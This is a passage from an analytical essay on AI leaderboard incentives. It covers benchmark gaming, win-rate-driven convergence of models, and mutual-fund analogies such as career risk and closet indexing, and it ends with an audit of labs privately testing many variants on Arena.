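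The idea of giving every model the same preparation before a test comes from Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*), who wanted to make different benchmarks agree. Labs prepare their models more for some tests than for others, often by adding training data that resembles the task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025, *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*) show that this distorts comparisons, although they don't regard it as malpractice, unlike training on the test questions. Before giving the models the same preparation, Zhang et al. found an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of only 0.52 across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, which means that two benchmarks typically put about 76% of model pairs in the same order. The rankings agreed better afterward.

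Chen and colleagues tested the effect on incentives with five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on Winogrande, a test of whether a model can tell which noun a pronoun refers to, and fitted a curve to its scores. They then used the curves to calculate the smallest amount of extra training that would let any model pass the one above it. This was 18 steps of eight examples each without shared training, and 384,668 steps after 3,000 steps of shared training.

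Suppose a lab would run up to 1,000 extra training steps to gain a higher place. On the ordinary benchmark, it needs only 18, so the no-gaming condition fails. After 3,000 shared steps, it would need 384,668 more, so it does not game the benchmark.

Far less shared training would be enough in this case. Chen and colleagues use a simplified formula in which a model's score, suitably rescaled, rises with the logarithm of its training steps. In the pair of models that is hardest to keep in order, the weaker one starts about 13.7 steps from catching up and learns about a third as fast as the stronger. The shared training needed is then

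(1,000 / 13.7)^0.33 ≈ 4 steps

After those four steps, by the same law, the weaker model would need roughly 1,900 more steps to catch up, nearly twice what the place is worth. The shared training works so well here because the stronger model gains more from it, which widens the gap, and because each further step then improves the weaker model less.

These numbers are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The curves cover 3,000 steps, so the figure of 384,668 extrapolates more than a hundredfold beyond them. All five models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and Chen and colleagues used size as a stand-in for quality, which they couldn't observe. They acknowledge that models from different labs would be closer in quality. Rival frontier models are much closer, so they would probably need more shared training to keep them ranked by quality. On another benchmark, HellaSwag,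 further training could not raise a smaller model's score to a larger one's, so there was no temptation to remove.

The method also makes testing more expensive, and a model's score may reflect both how well it already performs a task and how quickly it learns it. For a closed model, the lab would have to let the leaderboard's operators train it. The method needs training examples too, although *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that works without them and still made the rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, more similar. It is less clear how tune-before-test could apply to Arena, where users ask whatever they like.

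### Win rate and the pull towards one profile

Chen and colleagues describe quality with a single number, so their game can't show whether models develop similar strengths and weaknesses. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) gives each model a separate value on each of several tasks. Users choose a model for each task. They tend to pick the better one but make mistakes, especially when two models are close in value. In the examples below, users choosing between two models pick the one with a one-point lead 73% of the time. Producers want the highest average win rate across all tasks.

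Suppose that a rival scores 5 on each of two tasks, and a new producer has a fixed number of points to divide between them. Its average win rate would be:

| Points available | Divided equally | All on one task |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27% | 48% |
| 12 | 73% | 50% |

With 8 points, the newcomer should specialize, since dividing them equally would leave it behind on both tasks. With 12, it should divide them equally. Putting all 12 on one task would give it a seven-point lead there, but that wins only slightly more often than a three-point lead (99.9% against 95%), so most of the lead is wasted. In this example, the best choice switches at 10 points, the rival's total.

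Donahue and Raghavan prove more generally that a sufficiently strong newcomer should make its win rate equal on every task, which means copying the competition's pattern of scores. If the rival scored 7 and 3 instead, a newcomer with 12 points would do best with 8 and 4, one point better on each task. The cosine similarity between the two profiles is 0.998, so the new model is almost the same product, but slightly better.

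Users, however, would prefer a newcomer with 12 and 0 to one with 6 and 6. Against the rival with 5 and 5, the 12-and-0 model gives them an expected total value of about 17 over the two tasks, because they can use it for the first task and mostly stay with the old model for the second. The 6-and-6 model gives them about 11.5.

Donahue and Raghavan therefore propose a weighted win rate, which multiplies a model's chance of being chosen by the value of its answer. If the newcomer divides its 12 points equally, it averages 0.73 × 6, or about 4.4 per task. If it puts them all on one task, it averages about 6.0, so it now does better by specializing. A leaderboard could get these values by asking users for a star rating with each vote. The weighted win rate leaves users better off whenever a newcomer is strong enough for the theorem about equal win rates to apply.

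The result is similar when two producers make small changes to existing models instead of building new ones. If a producer wins a share p of choices on a task, a small improvement raises its win rate in proportion to p(1 − p). The gain is the same for both producers because their shares are p and 1 − p. If they split wins 50–50 in coding and 90–10 in writing, the gain is proportional to 0.25 in coding and 0.09 in writing, so both work on coding. Users would gain more if the two worked on different tasks. Under the weighted win rate, the producers choose different tasks only if their models already differ enough.

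Both the weighted and the ordinary win rate can also reward improvements that harm users. Suppose one model scores 5 on a task and a second model improves from 1 to 4. Users now choose the second model, which is still worse, 27% of the time instead of 2%, so the average value they receive falls from about 4.93 to 4.73. Donahue and Raghavan prove that, with two producers making small changes, the weighted win rate can do worse than the ordinary one only if one producer is in the second model's position on both of the tasks it might improve.

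A more practical objection is that leaderboards use win rates because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to score each one. Specialized models are also less useful to people who can't keep track of many of them.

Real benchmarks have maximum scores, which makes the difference less extreme. Donahue and Raghavan ran a simulation with data from MT-Bench-101, a test with thirteen tasks, each scored up to 10. They gave a new model 120 points to divide among the tasks against three weak rivals. The model would maximize its win rate by scoring between 6.1 and 10 on every task, and the weighted version by scoring 10 on twelve tasks and 0 on the thirteenth.

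### What labs are good at making

Donahue and Raghavan assume that gaining a point takes the same resources on every task. Raman and colleagues give each lab its own production function, a rule that turns investment into capabilities. The labs choose their investments at the same time, and each maximizes its win rate minus its costs.

If two labs have the same production function, there is an equilibrium in which they build identical models. If their production functions are nearly the same, their models will be nearly the same, provided that small differences between the labs don't cause large changes in their investment. Labs that hire from each other and read the same research could therefore build similar models because their methods have become similar. The leaderboard contributes by rewarding every lab for the same capabilities.

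Comparative advantage works against this. In their first example, two capabilities, say coding and writing, count equally. The same investment gives lab 1 four times as much coding ability as lab 2, and lab 2 four times as much writing ability as lab 1. Returns diminish, and each unit of investment costs 1/18 of the value of a guaranteed win. In equilibrium, lab 1 invests one unit in coding and nothing in writing, while lab 2 does the reverse. A little more investment in coding would then return 1/18 per unit to lab 1, exactly what it costs. In writing, where lab 1 is less productive and further behind, the return would be only 1/36. By the same calculation, the labs would still specialize this way as long as each was at least twice as productive as its rival in its own subject.

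Different methods don't guarantee different models, however. In another of their examples, one capability counts for 65% of the result and the other for 35%. Suppose that the first is coding and the second is writing, and that labs can invest in data or computing. Lab 1 gets most of its coding ability from computing, and lab 2 gets most of its coding ability from data. Each spends everything on its own best route to coding, and they end up with these abilities:

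| | Spends on | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 | computing only | 0.326 | 0.022 |
| Lab 2 | data only | 0.292 | 0.021 |

The cosine between their profiles is 0.99999, even though the labs spend their money in completely different ways. They resemble Petajisto's hypothetical fund, which owns quite different shares from its index but earns almost the same return. Whether labs have converged has to be judged by comparing what their models can do, because a list of their methods could make the labs look either more or less alike than they are.

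Raman and colleagues also give conditions under which labs' levels converge over time. All labs must face diminishing returns, and a lab that trails in some capability must still have enough room to improve it easily. The trailing lab then has an incentive to improve, and it closes the gap with the leader by doing so. Labs could reach the same level with different capability profiles, and Raman and colleagues report roughly this pattern in Arena's data.

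### When similarity is costly

*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) includes a penalty for similarity itself, which labs in the models above don't face. Its contestants are people who use AI tools to produce content, such as advertisements or stories, and who earn less when others produce the same thing. Raghavan compares them to players of Scattergories, a party game in which a player names, say, a fish beginning with S and scores only if nobody else gives the same answer.

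Suppose that two producers can each make one of two products, worth 3 and 2. If both make the same one, they share its value equally. A producer without competition would always make the first. But if both did so, each would earn 1.5, and either could earn 2 by switching. In equilibrium, each makes the first product with probability p, such that both products pay equally well:

3 × (1 − p/2) = 2 × (1 − (1 − p)/2)

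The solution is p = 4/5, so each producer makes the second product a fifth of the time. Raghavan proves that diversity grows as more competitors enter and as the penalty for duplication increases, but stays below the level that would be best for society. In this example, the best value of p is 3/5, which gives the products that reach the market an expected value of 3.8, compared with 3.6 in equilibrium. Producers choose the more valuable product too often because part of their gain comes at their rival's expense.

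This also gives the companies that make the tools a reason to differ. Raghavan shows that a tool that performs better when one person uses it alone can end up with a smaller market share than a worse tool when many people compete. In an experiment with AI models playing Scattergories, the best answer from Llama 3.1 was valid 92% of the time, compared with 68% for Phi-3.5. But with enough players, those using Phi-3.5 scored higher because it could produce a wider range of valid answers. A benchmark that tests one answer at a time would rank the two models in the wrong order for this kind of competition.

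The result applies only to markets that penalize similarity, such as fiction, where two novelists have reason to avoid the same plot. Two accountants who ask an AI about the same tax rule want the same correct answer. If most customers use AI as the accountants do, the pressure towards diversity will be weak.

### Why the models disagree

A newcomer has 12 points to divide between two tasks, and its rival has 5 points on each. If the newcomer wants to maximize its win rate, it should put 6 points on each task.

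Suppose the lab cares only about its rank on a composite index that weights both tasks equally. Any division of the points gives the same total and puts it ahead of the rival, so it has no reason to prefer one profile to another. But if the lead is small, the rival has a strong reason to prepare for the test and retake first place, as in Chen and colleagues' game. A win rate, by contrast, rises a little with every improvement, even if the ranking doesn't change, so a lab that can't catch the leader still has a reason to improve.

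Alternatively, suppose that the newcomer still wants a high win rate but is far better at improving one task than the other. It may then specialize, like the labs in the first example from Raman and colleagues, because dividing its resources equally would waste much of its talent. Donahue and Raghavan rule out this difference in ability by letting a producer move points freely between tasks. If customers also paid less for a product that resembled the rival's, as in Raghavan's model of content producers, the newcomer would have another reason to differ.

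What rivals can do also matters. In Donahue and Raghavan's model, a newcomer designs its product from scratch while its rivals' products stay fixed, and established producers adjust theirs in small steps. In Raman and colleagues' model, all the labs can adjust their investments until none wants to change further. A real frontier lab combines these behaviors. It adjusts an existing model every few weeks, but it may take much longer to develop a new kind of strength, and its rivals will respond in the meantime.

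*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) describes a market in which platforms choose which company's model to offer their users. The platforms may all choose the same model or choose different ones, depending on the models' average quality and their appeal to particular groups of users.

Win rate also affects leaders and followers differently. In Donahue and Raghavan's example, the stronger newcomer imitates and the weaker one specializes. Similarly, the leading lab in the tournament examples gained by copying its pursuer. If this is right, the most capable models should resemble one another more than smaller labs' models resemble them, unless the top labs differ enough in what they are good at making.

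### Where safety would fit

None of these game-theory models includes safety as a separate goal. Chen and colleagues count only what the lab itself spends on effort. If a lab moves staff from safety testing to benchmark training, it will count their salaries but not the added risk to people outside the lab. Labs will therefore pursue higher ranks that aren't worth the spending and the risk combined.

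In the game-theory models with several tasks, safety could be added as a weighted task. Raman and colleagues note that evaluators can steer investment by changing the weights, so a larger weight for safety should attract more work on it. But an ordinary win rate only compares AI models with each other, so it wouldn't change if all the labs' models became less safe by the same amount.

The weighted win rate would show such a decline. If two labs each scored 5 on safety and both fell to 3, each lab's result on that task would drop from 2.5 to 1.5. This would help only if raters could recognize unsafe behaviour and cared about harm to others. The weighted win rate also encourages producers to concentrate on the tasks that reward them most and give up the rest, as the model in the simulation did with its thirteenth task. If safety were the least rewarding task, a lab would do best by abandoning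 it, unless a separate rule set a minimum.

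## Studies of fund managers: career risk, tournaments and closet index funds

Fund managers offer a good test of these theories because much of what they do is public. American mutual funds report their returns and holdings, and the research firm Morningstar records who runs each fund. Economists can therefore compare what a manager did with how well it worked and whether he kept his job. There are too few frontier labs for such a study.

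### Who loses the job

Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, followed 453 people who were sole managers of a growth fund or a growth-and-income fund at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They had 1,320 observations, one per year for each manager's fund. In 242 of these, the manager no longer ran the fund a year later.

The records don't show who was fired, so Chevalier and Ellison inferred it from what each manager did next. They counted 38 cases as promotions because the manager reappeared in charge of more money. They counted 204 cases, 15.5% of all observations, as terminations, though some of these managers probably left by choice. In 106 of the 204, the manager reappeared in charge of less money, and in the other 98 he ran no fund in the database. Only four of those 98 managers were over 60, so few were retiring. The 98 had trailed similar funds by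 an average of 2.5 percentage points in the year they left, while the promoted managers had beaten similar funds by 1.5.

Poor results increased the risk of termination more for younger managers. Chevalier and Ellison measured performance by alpha, the return above or below what a fund's sensitivity to the market would predict. An alpha ten points below the mean raised the chance of termination by 7.2 percentage points for a manager of average age, which was 44, and by 14 percentage points for a manager ten years younger. They estimated that the effect disappears at about age 57. One explanation is that an employer who has watched a manager for twenty years learns little from one more bad year. Another is that older managers have made themselves hard to remove.

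Underperformance also raised young managers' risk of termination more than outperformance lowered it. Below the age of 45, each point of negative alpha raised the chance of termination by 1.72 percentage points, while each point of positive alpha lowered it by only 0.32. Suppose that a 35-year-old can either match the market or make a bet that leaves him five points ahead or five points behind, with equal odds. Winning would lower his risk of termination by 1.6 percentage points and losing would raise it by 8.6, so the bet would raise his risk by an average of 3.5 percentage points. He has good reason to refuse it, even though it costs his clients nothing on average. Among managers aged 45 and over, the corresponding figures were 0.23 for negative alpha and 0.40 for positive alpha, too close to tell apart.

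### The price of an unusual portfolio

A manager could also lose his job because of how he had invested, regardless of his results. To measure how unusual a fund's investments were, Chevalier and Ellison compared its holdings in ten industry sectors with the average for funds of its type, squared the differences, added them up and took the square root. A fund that holds 14 percentage points more than its peers in technology and 14 points less in retail scores about 0.20, the average score. If both gaps widen to 22 points, the score rises by one standard deviation. The table shows the effect of such a rise on a manager's career, apart from the effect of his returns.

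| Manager | Change in chance of termination (percentage points) | Change in chance of promotion (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 35, trailed the market | +4.5 | −0.1 |
| Aged 35, beat the market | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Aged 45, trailed the market | +2.7 | +0.2 |
| Aged 45, beat the market | +0.4 | +0.9 |

The two termination figures for managers who trailed the market and the two promotion figures for managers who beat it are statistically significant. The other figures could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the figures mean that a 35-year-old with even odds of beating the market adds about 3.3 percentage points to his risk of termination by choosing unusual sectors, and about 0.9 percentage points to his chance of promotion. That choice benefits him only if he values a promotion more than three and a half times as much as keeping his job. This ratio is rough because the data include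 only 38 promotions.

Jeff Vinik, Robert Stansky's predecessor at Fidelity Magellan, concentrated the fund in technology shares in 1995 and beat 80% of growth funds. In 1996 he moved heavily into cash and bonds, fell six points behind the market, and left after much criticism in the press. Chevalier and Ellison quote the New York Times' verdict that what got him into trouble was "not his underperformance, but how he did it".

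Managers were penalized for differing from their peers rather than from the index. The average growth fund's return varied by 5.4 percentage points a year around what the market's movements would predict. A manager who bought the whole market would have had almost no such variation, which would have made her unusual among her peers. Chevalier and Ellison found that a 35-year-old manager with an unusually high or low level of this variation was 5.5 percentage points more likely to lose her job if she also trailed the market. Young managers therefore had a reason to stay near the index, because falling behind it hurt them more than beating it helped, and a separate reason to stay near each other.

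They seem to have responded to both. In a larger sample of 1,835 fund-years, managers ten years younger than average took about 7% less risk unrelated to the market. Their sector choices were 11% closer to those of similar funds, and their level of risk was 12% closer. These differences are modest, and age, fund size, fund type and year together explain only 8 to 10% of the variation in how unusual a portfolio was.

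Comparing managers of different ages also can't prove that fear of dismissal caused the difference. The older managers are the ones who lasted in the profession, and their employers may have trusted them with more freedom. But the same pattern appears in related professions. Chevalier and Ellison cite studies in which economic forecasters moved further from the consensus as they aged, and young stock analysts stayed closer to it than older ones.

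Fund companies may fire some managers to reassure investors. Investors usually take money out of a fund that does badly, and Chevalier and Ellison estimated that replacing its manager cut the outflow by almost half. The estimate became less certain when they allowed for the possibility that companies replace managers who are already unpopular. If the estimate is right, a company could gain from firing a manager after a bad year even if it thought the year was bad luck.

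### Do the losers gamble?

Managers also compete for bonuses. In *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, an article in the magazine strategy+business, Keith Brown and Laura Starks describe a typical scheme. A manager whose fund finishes the year in the top quarter of comparable funds gets a bonus equal to his salary. A manager in the next quarter of funds gets half his salary as a bonus, and one below the median gets no bonus. Investors reward the fund company in a similar way, by moving money into funds with high returns while mostly leaving it in those with low ones.

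A manager certain to finish just below the median will get no bonus. A gamble with an equal chance of finishing in each quarter of the ranking would raise his expected bonus to 37.5% of his salary. The same gamble would lower the expected bonus of a manager certain to finish in the second quarter, who would otherwise get 50%. Managers who are behind at mid-year should therefore take more risk, and those who are ahead should take less.

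Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth-oriented funds. Each year they split the funds at the median mid-year return, then compared the volatility of each fund's returns before and after mid-year. Funds below the median raised their volatility more than funds above it did. The effect was much stronger in the last years of the data, which ended in 1991, and Brown, Harlow and Starks link this to growing press coverage of fund rankings.

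Later economists disputed whether the effect was real. Brown and colleagues had estimated volatility from monthly returns, which gave them only six observations per half-year. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the test with daily returns and found no effect. Correlation between a fund's returns on successive days had biased the monthly estimates.

Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found a different flaw, which he called a sorting bias. Ranking funds by their returns in the first half of the year also tends to sort them by risk. If the market has risen, the winners will mostly be funds that happened to hold riskier shares than usual, and the losers funds that held safer ones. As both return to their normal level of risk, the losers' risk rises, which looks like a response to rank even when no manager is reacting to it. After correcting for this,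 Schwarz still found that the losers raised their risk.

Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008) argued in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking* that earlier studies disagreed because they combined years of rising and falling markets. In a rising market, investors put more money into funds, a top rank brings a large bonus, and a dismissed manager can easily find another job. In a falling market, the bonus is smaller, and companies close their weakest funds and open few new ones. They therefore expected managers who were behind to take more risk in rising markets and less in falling ones.

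Kempf and colleagues used 18,924 yearly fund observations from 1980 to 2003. They calculated each portfolio's risk from its holdings and used the shares' volatility in the first half of the year for both halves, so the measure changed only if the manager changed the portfolio. When the market was up at mid-year, lower-ranked managers raised their risk relative to higher-ranked ones. In the seven years when it was down, the top-ranked managers raised their risk relative to the bottom-ranked ones by about 10.5% of the average level. The two effects cancelled out almost exactly over the whole period, so pooling all the years would have shown no effect.

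Schwarz's argument suggests another explanation. In a falling market the riskier funds end up among the losers, so a drift back to their normal risk levels would make the losers look cautious, which is the pattern Kempf and colleagues found. They also found that managers whose funds had turned out riskier than intended in the first half cut back in the second. Their main result survived when they allowed for this, but that doesn't rule out that some managers were just returning to their usual portfolios.

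Another study, *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking*, fits Zwiebel's prediction that managers in the middle are the most conventional. In its large sample, fund managers who had done much better or much worse than their peers took more risk relative to those peers than managers in between did, a U-shaped relationship. Other things being equal, managers in more danger of losing their jobs took less risk.

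*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) models several funds competing over a number of periods. All the funds begin by taking as much risk as they can, and those that are behind continue to do so. In the final period, the leader cuts its risk, but only if its lead is large enough to be worth protecting. The paper reports support for this in data on funds with similar styles. Earlier comparisons of losers with winners could easily have missed this effect, because the gap in risk between the two groups widens whether the losers take more risk or the leader takes less.

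The evidence that rank affects risk-taking is fairly good. But how people respond to a low rank depends on what they could lose, and some of the effect may come from those at the top, so the popular account, in which whoever is behind gambles, is too simple.

### Young managers in the technology bubble

A few years after Chevalier and Ellison's data end, young managers' behaviour looked like the opposite of caution. Greenwood and Nagel (2008), in *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles*, studied American share funds during the technology boom of the late 1990s. They identified the shares at the centre of the boom by their very high prices relative to the companies' sales. Such shares on the Nasdaq exchange nearly quadrupled in price in about two years, then lost the whole gain in the next two.

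At the end of 1997, managers aged 35 or younger held slightly fewer technology shares than other managers with the same style of fund. By the peak in March 2000 they held far more. The logarithm of a fund's price-to-sales ratio was about 0.02 lower for each additional year of the manager's age, so a 25-year-old manager's shares cost about 2.2 times as much per dollar of sales as a 65-year-old's. Unlike older managers, young managers bought more technology shares after quarters in which the sector had done well and sold after quarters in which it had done badly.

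Greenwood and Nagel think inexperience led these managers to crowd into the same shares, because people who had seen only a few years of markets, nearly all of them good, expected the recent trend to continue. They doubt that this was herding, since a manager who is afraid to stand out should stay close to funds with the same style, and on technology these managers moved away from them. Even in these years, young managers' total returns stayed slightly closer to their market benchmarks than older managers' did. A portfolio can thus look conventional by a general measure and still carry a large, shared bet that barely shows up in that measure.

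Young managers beat the market before the peak and trailed it afterwards, so their average performance relative to the market was about zero over the whole period. But most of their clients weren't invested for the whole period. The average young manager's fund roughly quadrupled in size between the end of 1997 and March 2000, largely because new money came in shortly before the crash. When prices fell, investors did not withdraw significantly more from these funds than from others of the same type, so the fund companies kept the clients and their fees while the clients bore the losses.

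### Closet index funds: what they earn

Chevalier and Ellison's managers leaned towards each other by a tenth or so. A closet indexer goes much further. To find out what this does to returns, Petajisto used a method that he and the economist Martijn Cremers had published in 2009. He sorted American share funds by Active Share and then by tracking error, left out the funds that openly follow an index, and divided the rest into five groups. These are their averages for 1990–2009:

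| Group | Active Share | Tracking error | Annual fees | Return against market benchmark, before costs | After costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock pickers | 97% | 8.5% | 1.41% | +2.61% | +1.26% |
| Concentrated funds | 98% | 15.8% | 1.60% | +1.64% | −0.25% |
| Factor bets | 79% | 10.4% | 1.34% | +0.06% | −1.28% |
| Moderately active | 83% | 5.9% | 1.25% | +0.82% | −0.52% |
| Closet indexers | 59% | 3.5% | 1.05% | +0.44% | −0.91% |

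Stock pickers choose companies that differ from the index but spread them across industries. Concentrated funds also choose unusual companies, but bet heavily on a few industries or themes. Funds classed as "factor bets" mostly make these broad bets. Closet indexers roughly matched their benchmarks before costs and trailed them by slightly less than their fees after costs.

They look cheap beside stock pickers, but not if one counts only the part of the portfolio that the manager chose. Cremers and Curtis, in *Do Mutual Fund Investors Get What They Pay For?*, propose a measure called Active Fee, which charges the part of the portfolio that matches the index at the price of an index fund and assigns the rest of the fee to the part that differs:

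Active Fee = (fee − (1 − Active Share) × index fund's fee) / Active Share

If an index fund costs 0.12%, the average closet indexer in Petajisto's table has an Active Fee of about 1.7%, and the average stock picker about 1.5%. Cremers and Curtis found many funds with Active Fees above 2%, the standard hedge fund management fee.

Petajisto calculated that ten more points of Active Share predicted 0.74 points more return in the following year, but this may not mean that a higher Active Share produces better returns. The concentrated funds had the highest Active Share of all and still failed to beat their benchmarks after costs. They had looked better in the earlier data, which ended in 2003, and did badly afterwards, so the results depend partly on the period. Closet indexers' shortfall comes from their fees rather than from choosing bad shares, and an investor could have avoided most of it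 by buying a cheaper fund without checking its Active Share.

High Active Share is also more common among funds that buy small companies, so the measure might partly reflect which companies were in favour. Petajisto's own results are consistent with this. Ten more points of Active Share predicted 1.6 points of extra return for funds of small companies but only 0.9 for funds of large ones. When he compared funds only with others that bought companies of similar size, the stock pickers' advantage over their benchmarks fell from 1.26% to 0.89% a year after costs.

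Nobody assigned these managers an Active Share at random, either. If fund companies give more freedom to people they think are talented, then talent would explain both the unusual portfolio and the good return, and a mediocre manager would do no better by abandoning the index. Fees are a stronger argument against closet indexing, because clients pay for active management in a fund that can't beat the index by much.

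### A tenth or a third?

Estimates of the share of US mutual fund assets held by closet index funds differ by a factor of about three. Petajisto put it at a third at the end of 2009, while Cremers and Curtis, writing in about 2015, put it at "more than 10%".

The number of closet indexers depends on the Active Share cutoff. Petajisto counted funds with an Active Share between 20% and 60%, which made up 216 of the 1,380 funds in his table for 2009, or about 16%. Lowering the upper limit to 50% leaves only 96 funds, or 7%. A few of the funds this excludes are very large. The Growth Fund of America, then the largest stock fund in the country with $140 billion, had an Active Share of 54%. Closet indexers were on average about twice the size of other funds, so they made up 16% of the funds but held a third of the money.

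The Growth Fund of America also shows how the measure can mislead. Ten managers each ran part of the fund independently. Even if all ten had made bold bets, some of those bets would have cancelled out when Petajisto added the parts together.

Closet indexing peaked between 1999 and 2002, declined until 2006 and was almost back at its peak by the end of 2009, the year of the one-third estimate. Petajisto found that managers moved closer to the index when returns varied widely between shares and after the market had fallen. Wide variation makes any given bet more likely to leave a fund far behind the index. Managers may also find it more painful to trail the index when clients are losing money.

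Petajisto suggests another possible trigger, a 1998 US Securities and Exchange Commission requirement that every mutual fund name a market benchmark in its prospectus. This helped investors judge their managers, but it may also have given managers more reason to fear being seen to trail the benchmark. The timing fits, but the volatile market of those years could also be the explanation.

The choice of a cut-off has legal consequences. American law leaves each fund to describe itself as active or passive. Cremers and Curtis argue that a persistent closet indexer might be liable under the Securities Act for false statements in its prospectus, or under the Investment Company Act for excessive fees. They concede that nobody can define a closet index fund precisely enough for a court to deal with more than the worst cases. They would prefer the Securities and Exchange Commission to make every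 fund publish its Active Share and Active Fee, so that clients can decide for themselves.

### Would a skilled manager stay near the index?

*The Rise of Passive Investing and Active Mutual Fund Skill* (Huang, 2024) offers a more flattering explanation for closet indexing than timidity or worse. It begins with the growth of openly passive funds. As more money follows the index, less of it competes to find underpriced shares, so a skilled manager should be able to beat the index more often. Investors know this and become less forgiving, because when most good managers beat the index, failing to do so is stronger evidence that a manager isn't good.

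Huang tested the idea on American funds from 2004 to 2020. Active funds that trailed their benchmarks faced an added risk of closure, and this added risk rose by 14 to 24% when the passive share of their investment style grew by one standard deviation. The surviving funds later had lower tracking error, traded less and earned more similar returns. Huang thinks the survivors are mostly skilled managers who keep a few of their best ideas and put the rest of the money in the index, so that they reliably beat the benchmark by a small margin.

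Moving towards the index raises a manager's chance of beating it after fees only if she can drop her weakest ideas. Suppose that her choices should beat the index by 2% a year before fees, with a tracking error of 8%, and that her fund charges 1%. She has about a 55% chance of finishing the year ahead after fees. If she moves half of the money into the index, her expected lead before fees drops to 1% and her tracking error to 4%. The fee cancels that lead, and her chance falls to 50%. If the holdings she sold had added risk but no return, she would keep the 2% lead with a tracking error of 4%, and her chance would rise to 60%.

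The closet indexers in Petajisto's data don't look like the skilled managers Huang has in mind. Skilled managers should keep beating their benchmarks, but the fifth of closet indexers with the best results in one year trailed theirs by 0.36% the next year, while the top fifth of stock pickers beat theirs by 2.93%. The data end in 2009, and such managers may have become more common since.

Most of Huang's evidence also concerns tracking error, which a manager can keep low without copying the index. In 2009 the FMI Large Cap fund owned only 24 companies and had an Active Share of 95%, but its tracking error was 5.4%. Funds whose returns grow more alike therefore don't necessarily have the same holdings.

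### From funds to frontier labs

Fund managers face a prize near the top of the ranking and a penalty near the bottom. A frontier lab plausibly faces both, if customers prefer the leader and investors leave a lab that falls behind. Kempf and colleagues' result would then suggest that trailing labs take more risks when money is plentiful and copy proven methods when it is scarce. The doubts about that result also apply to this prediction.

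Fund managers' bonuses depend on where they stand at the end of December, so a manager who is behind in July knows how long he has left to catch up. Leaderboards have no such deadline. The closest equivalent may be a fundraising round or a long-planned release, and a study of labs would have to look for risk-taking around those dates. In Chen, Hughson and Stoughton's model, the leader cuts its risk only when its lead is comfortable, but the lead at the top of Arena's November table is narrow.

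Closet indexing has no close equivalent in AI, because a lab can't buy a top score the way a manager buys an index. The finding that closet indexers trail their index by roughly their fees therefore doesn't apply to labs. Chevalier and Ellison's finding that managers were penalized for holding portfolios unlike those of other managers is more relevant. If labs conform, they probably conform to each other, which they can do by building the same products, betting on the same research and releasing on the same schedule.

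Conformity may work differently among frontier AI labs because there are so few of them. Petajisto counted 1,380 funds in a single year, enough for a manager to go unnoticed by staying close to the average. Outsiders watch each frontier lab closely, and a lab that wants to be conventional has to pick particular rivals to follow, who can then respond. Researchers also can't estimate a five-point change in the risk of dismissal from a handful of chief executives. Leaderboards cover hundreds of models, so statistical tests for conformity in AI have to compare models instead of careers.

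A fund company can replace a manager without changing much else, but several frontier labs are run by their founders, who are probably harder to remove. Career risk may matter more to the people below them, who choose research projects and have to explain a disappointing model. Chevalier and Ellison's result about age is perhaps really about reputation, since an employer knows less about a younger manager. If so, a new lab or a newly appointed research head should be more conventional than an established one. The technology bubble is a reason not to rely on this prediction, because the least experienced managers invested most heavily in the newest companies, after seeing such investments make money for their whole careers.

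Funds and labs differ most in who bears the loss. A fund's clients chose the fund, can read its prospectus and can withdraw what is left of their money. If a lab's model disappoints, its investors lose in much the same way. But if a lab releases a dangerous model in a hurry to regain first place, many of those harmed will have had no dealings with it. Fund studies measure risk as variation in returns and have no equivalent of skipping a safety test. They give some support to the claim that people judged against rivals will conform or gamble, but they offer no evidence on whether labs will endanger outsiders for the sake of rank.

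## Audits and experiments: how far leaderboard scores are inflated

A model's score can rise without any gain in general ability. By chance, the voters may like its answers or the questions may suit it. The lab may have prepared it for the test, which sometimes also makes it more useful. Or the lab may have broken the test's rules or misled people about which model earned the score. Only rule-breaking and deception are cheating, but luck and preparation can also put the wrong model first. Most of the evidence comes from Arena, which publishes some of its votes and has been audited by researchers at one of the labs it ranks.

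### Private tests on Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues carried out this audit for *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the team worked at Cohere, a lab with its own models on Arena. They began to investigate when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than closed models.

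To find models that labs were testing privately, researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons from January to March 2025 and recorded how the unnamed models identified themselves. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten. Meta had another 16 on Arena's vision leaderboard, which tests how models handle images, for a total of 43. The team found none from academic labs. A lab could see the scores of all its variants and publish only the best one.

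Google may have been privately testing several variants at once as early as November 2024. A Google model took first place on 14 November, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a newer Google model regained the lead a day later. Singh and colleagues think Google could hardly have managed this otherwise, though they have no record of private tests from that time.

Arena, then called LMArena, denied favouring any lab. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any lab could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large labs submitted more models because they developed more. It also says that LMArena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Private testing was common, and LMArena's *Celebrating Community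 Impact* counts more than 300 such tests alongside more than 400 public models.

Choosing the best of many results inflates a score whichever lab does it, so equal access would make the leaderboard fair to labs but would not make the scores accurate.

### The best of 27 tries

Suppose a lab submits 27 equally good variants and publishes the one with the highest rating. Only a limited number of people vote on each variant, so each rating will be somewhat too high or too low by chance. If these errors follow a bell curve, the published rating will on average be about two standard deviations above the variants' true value.

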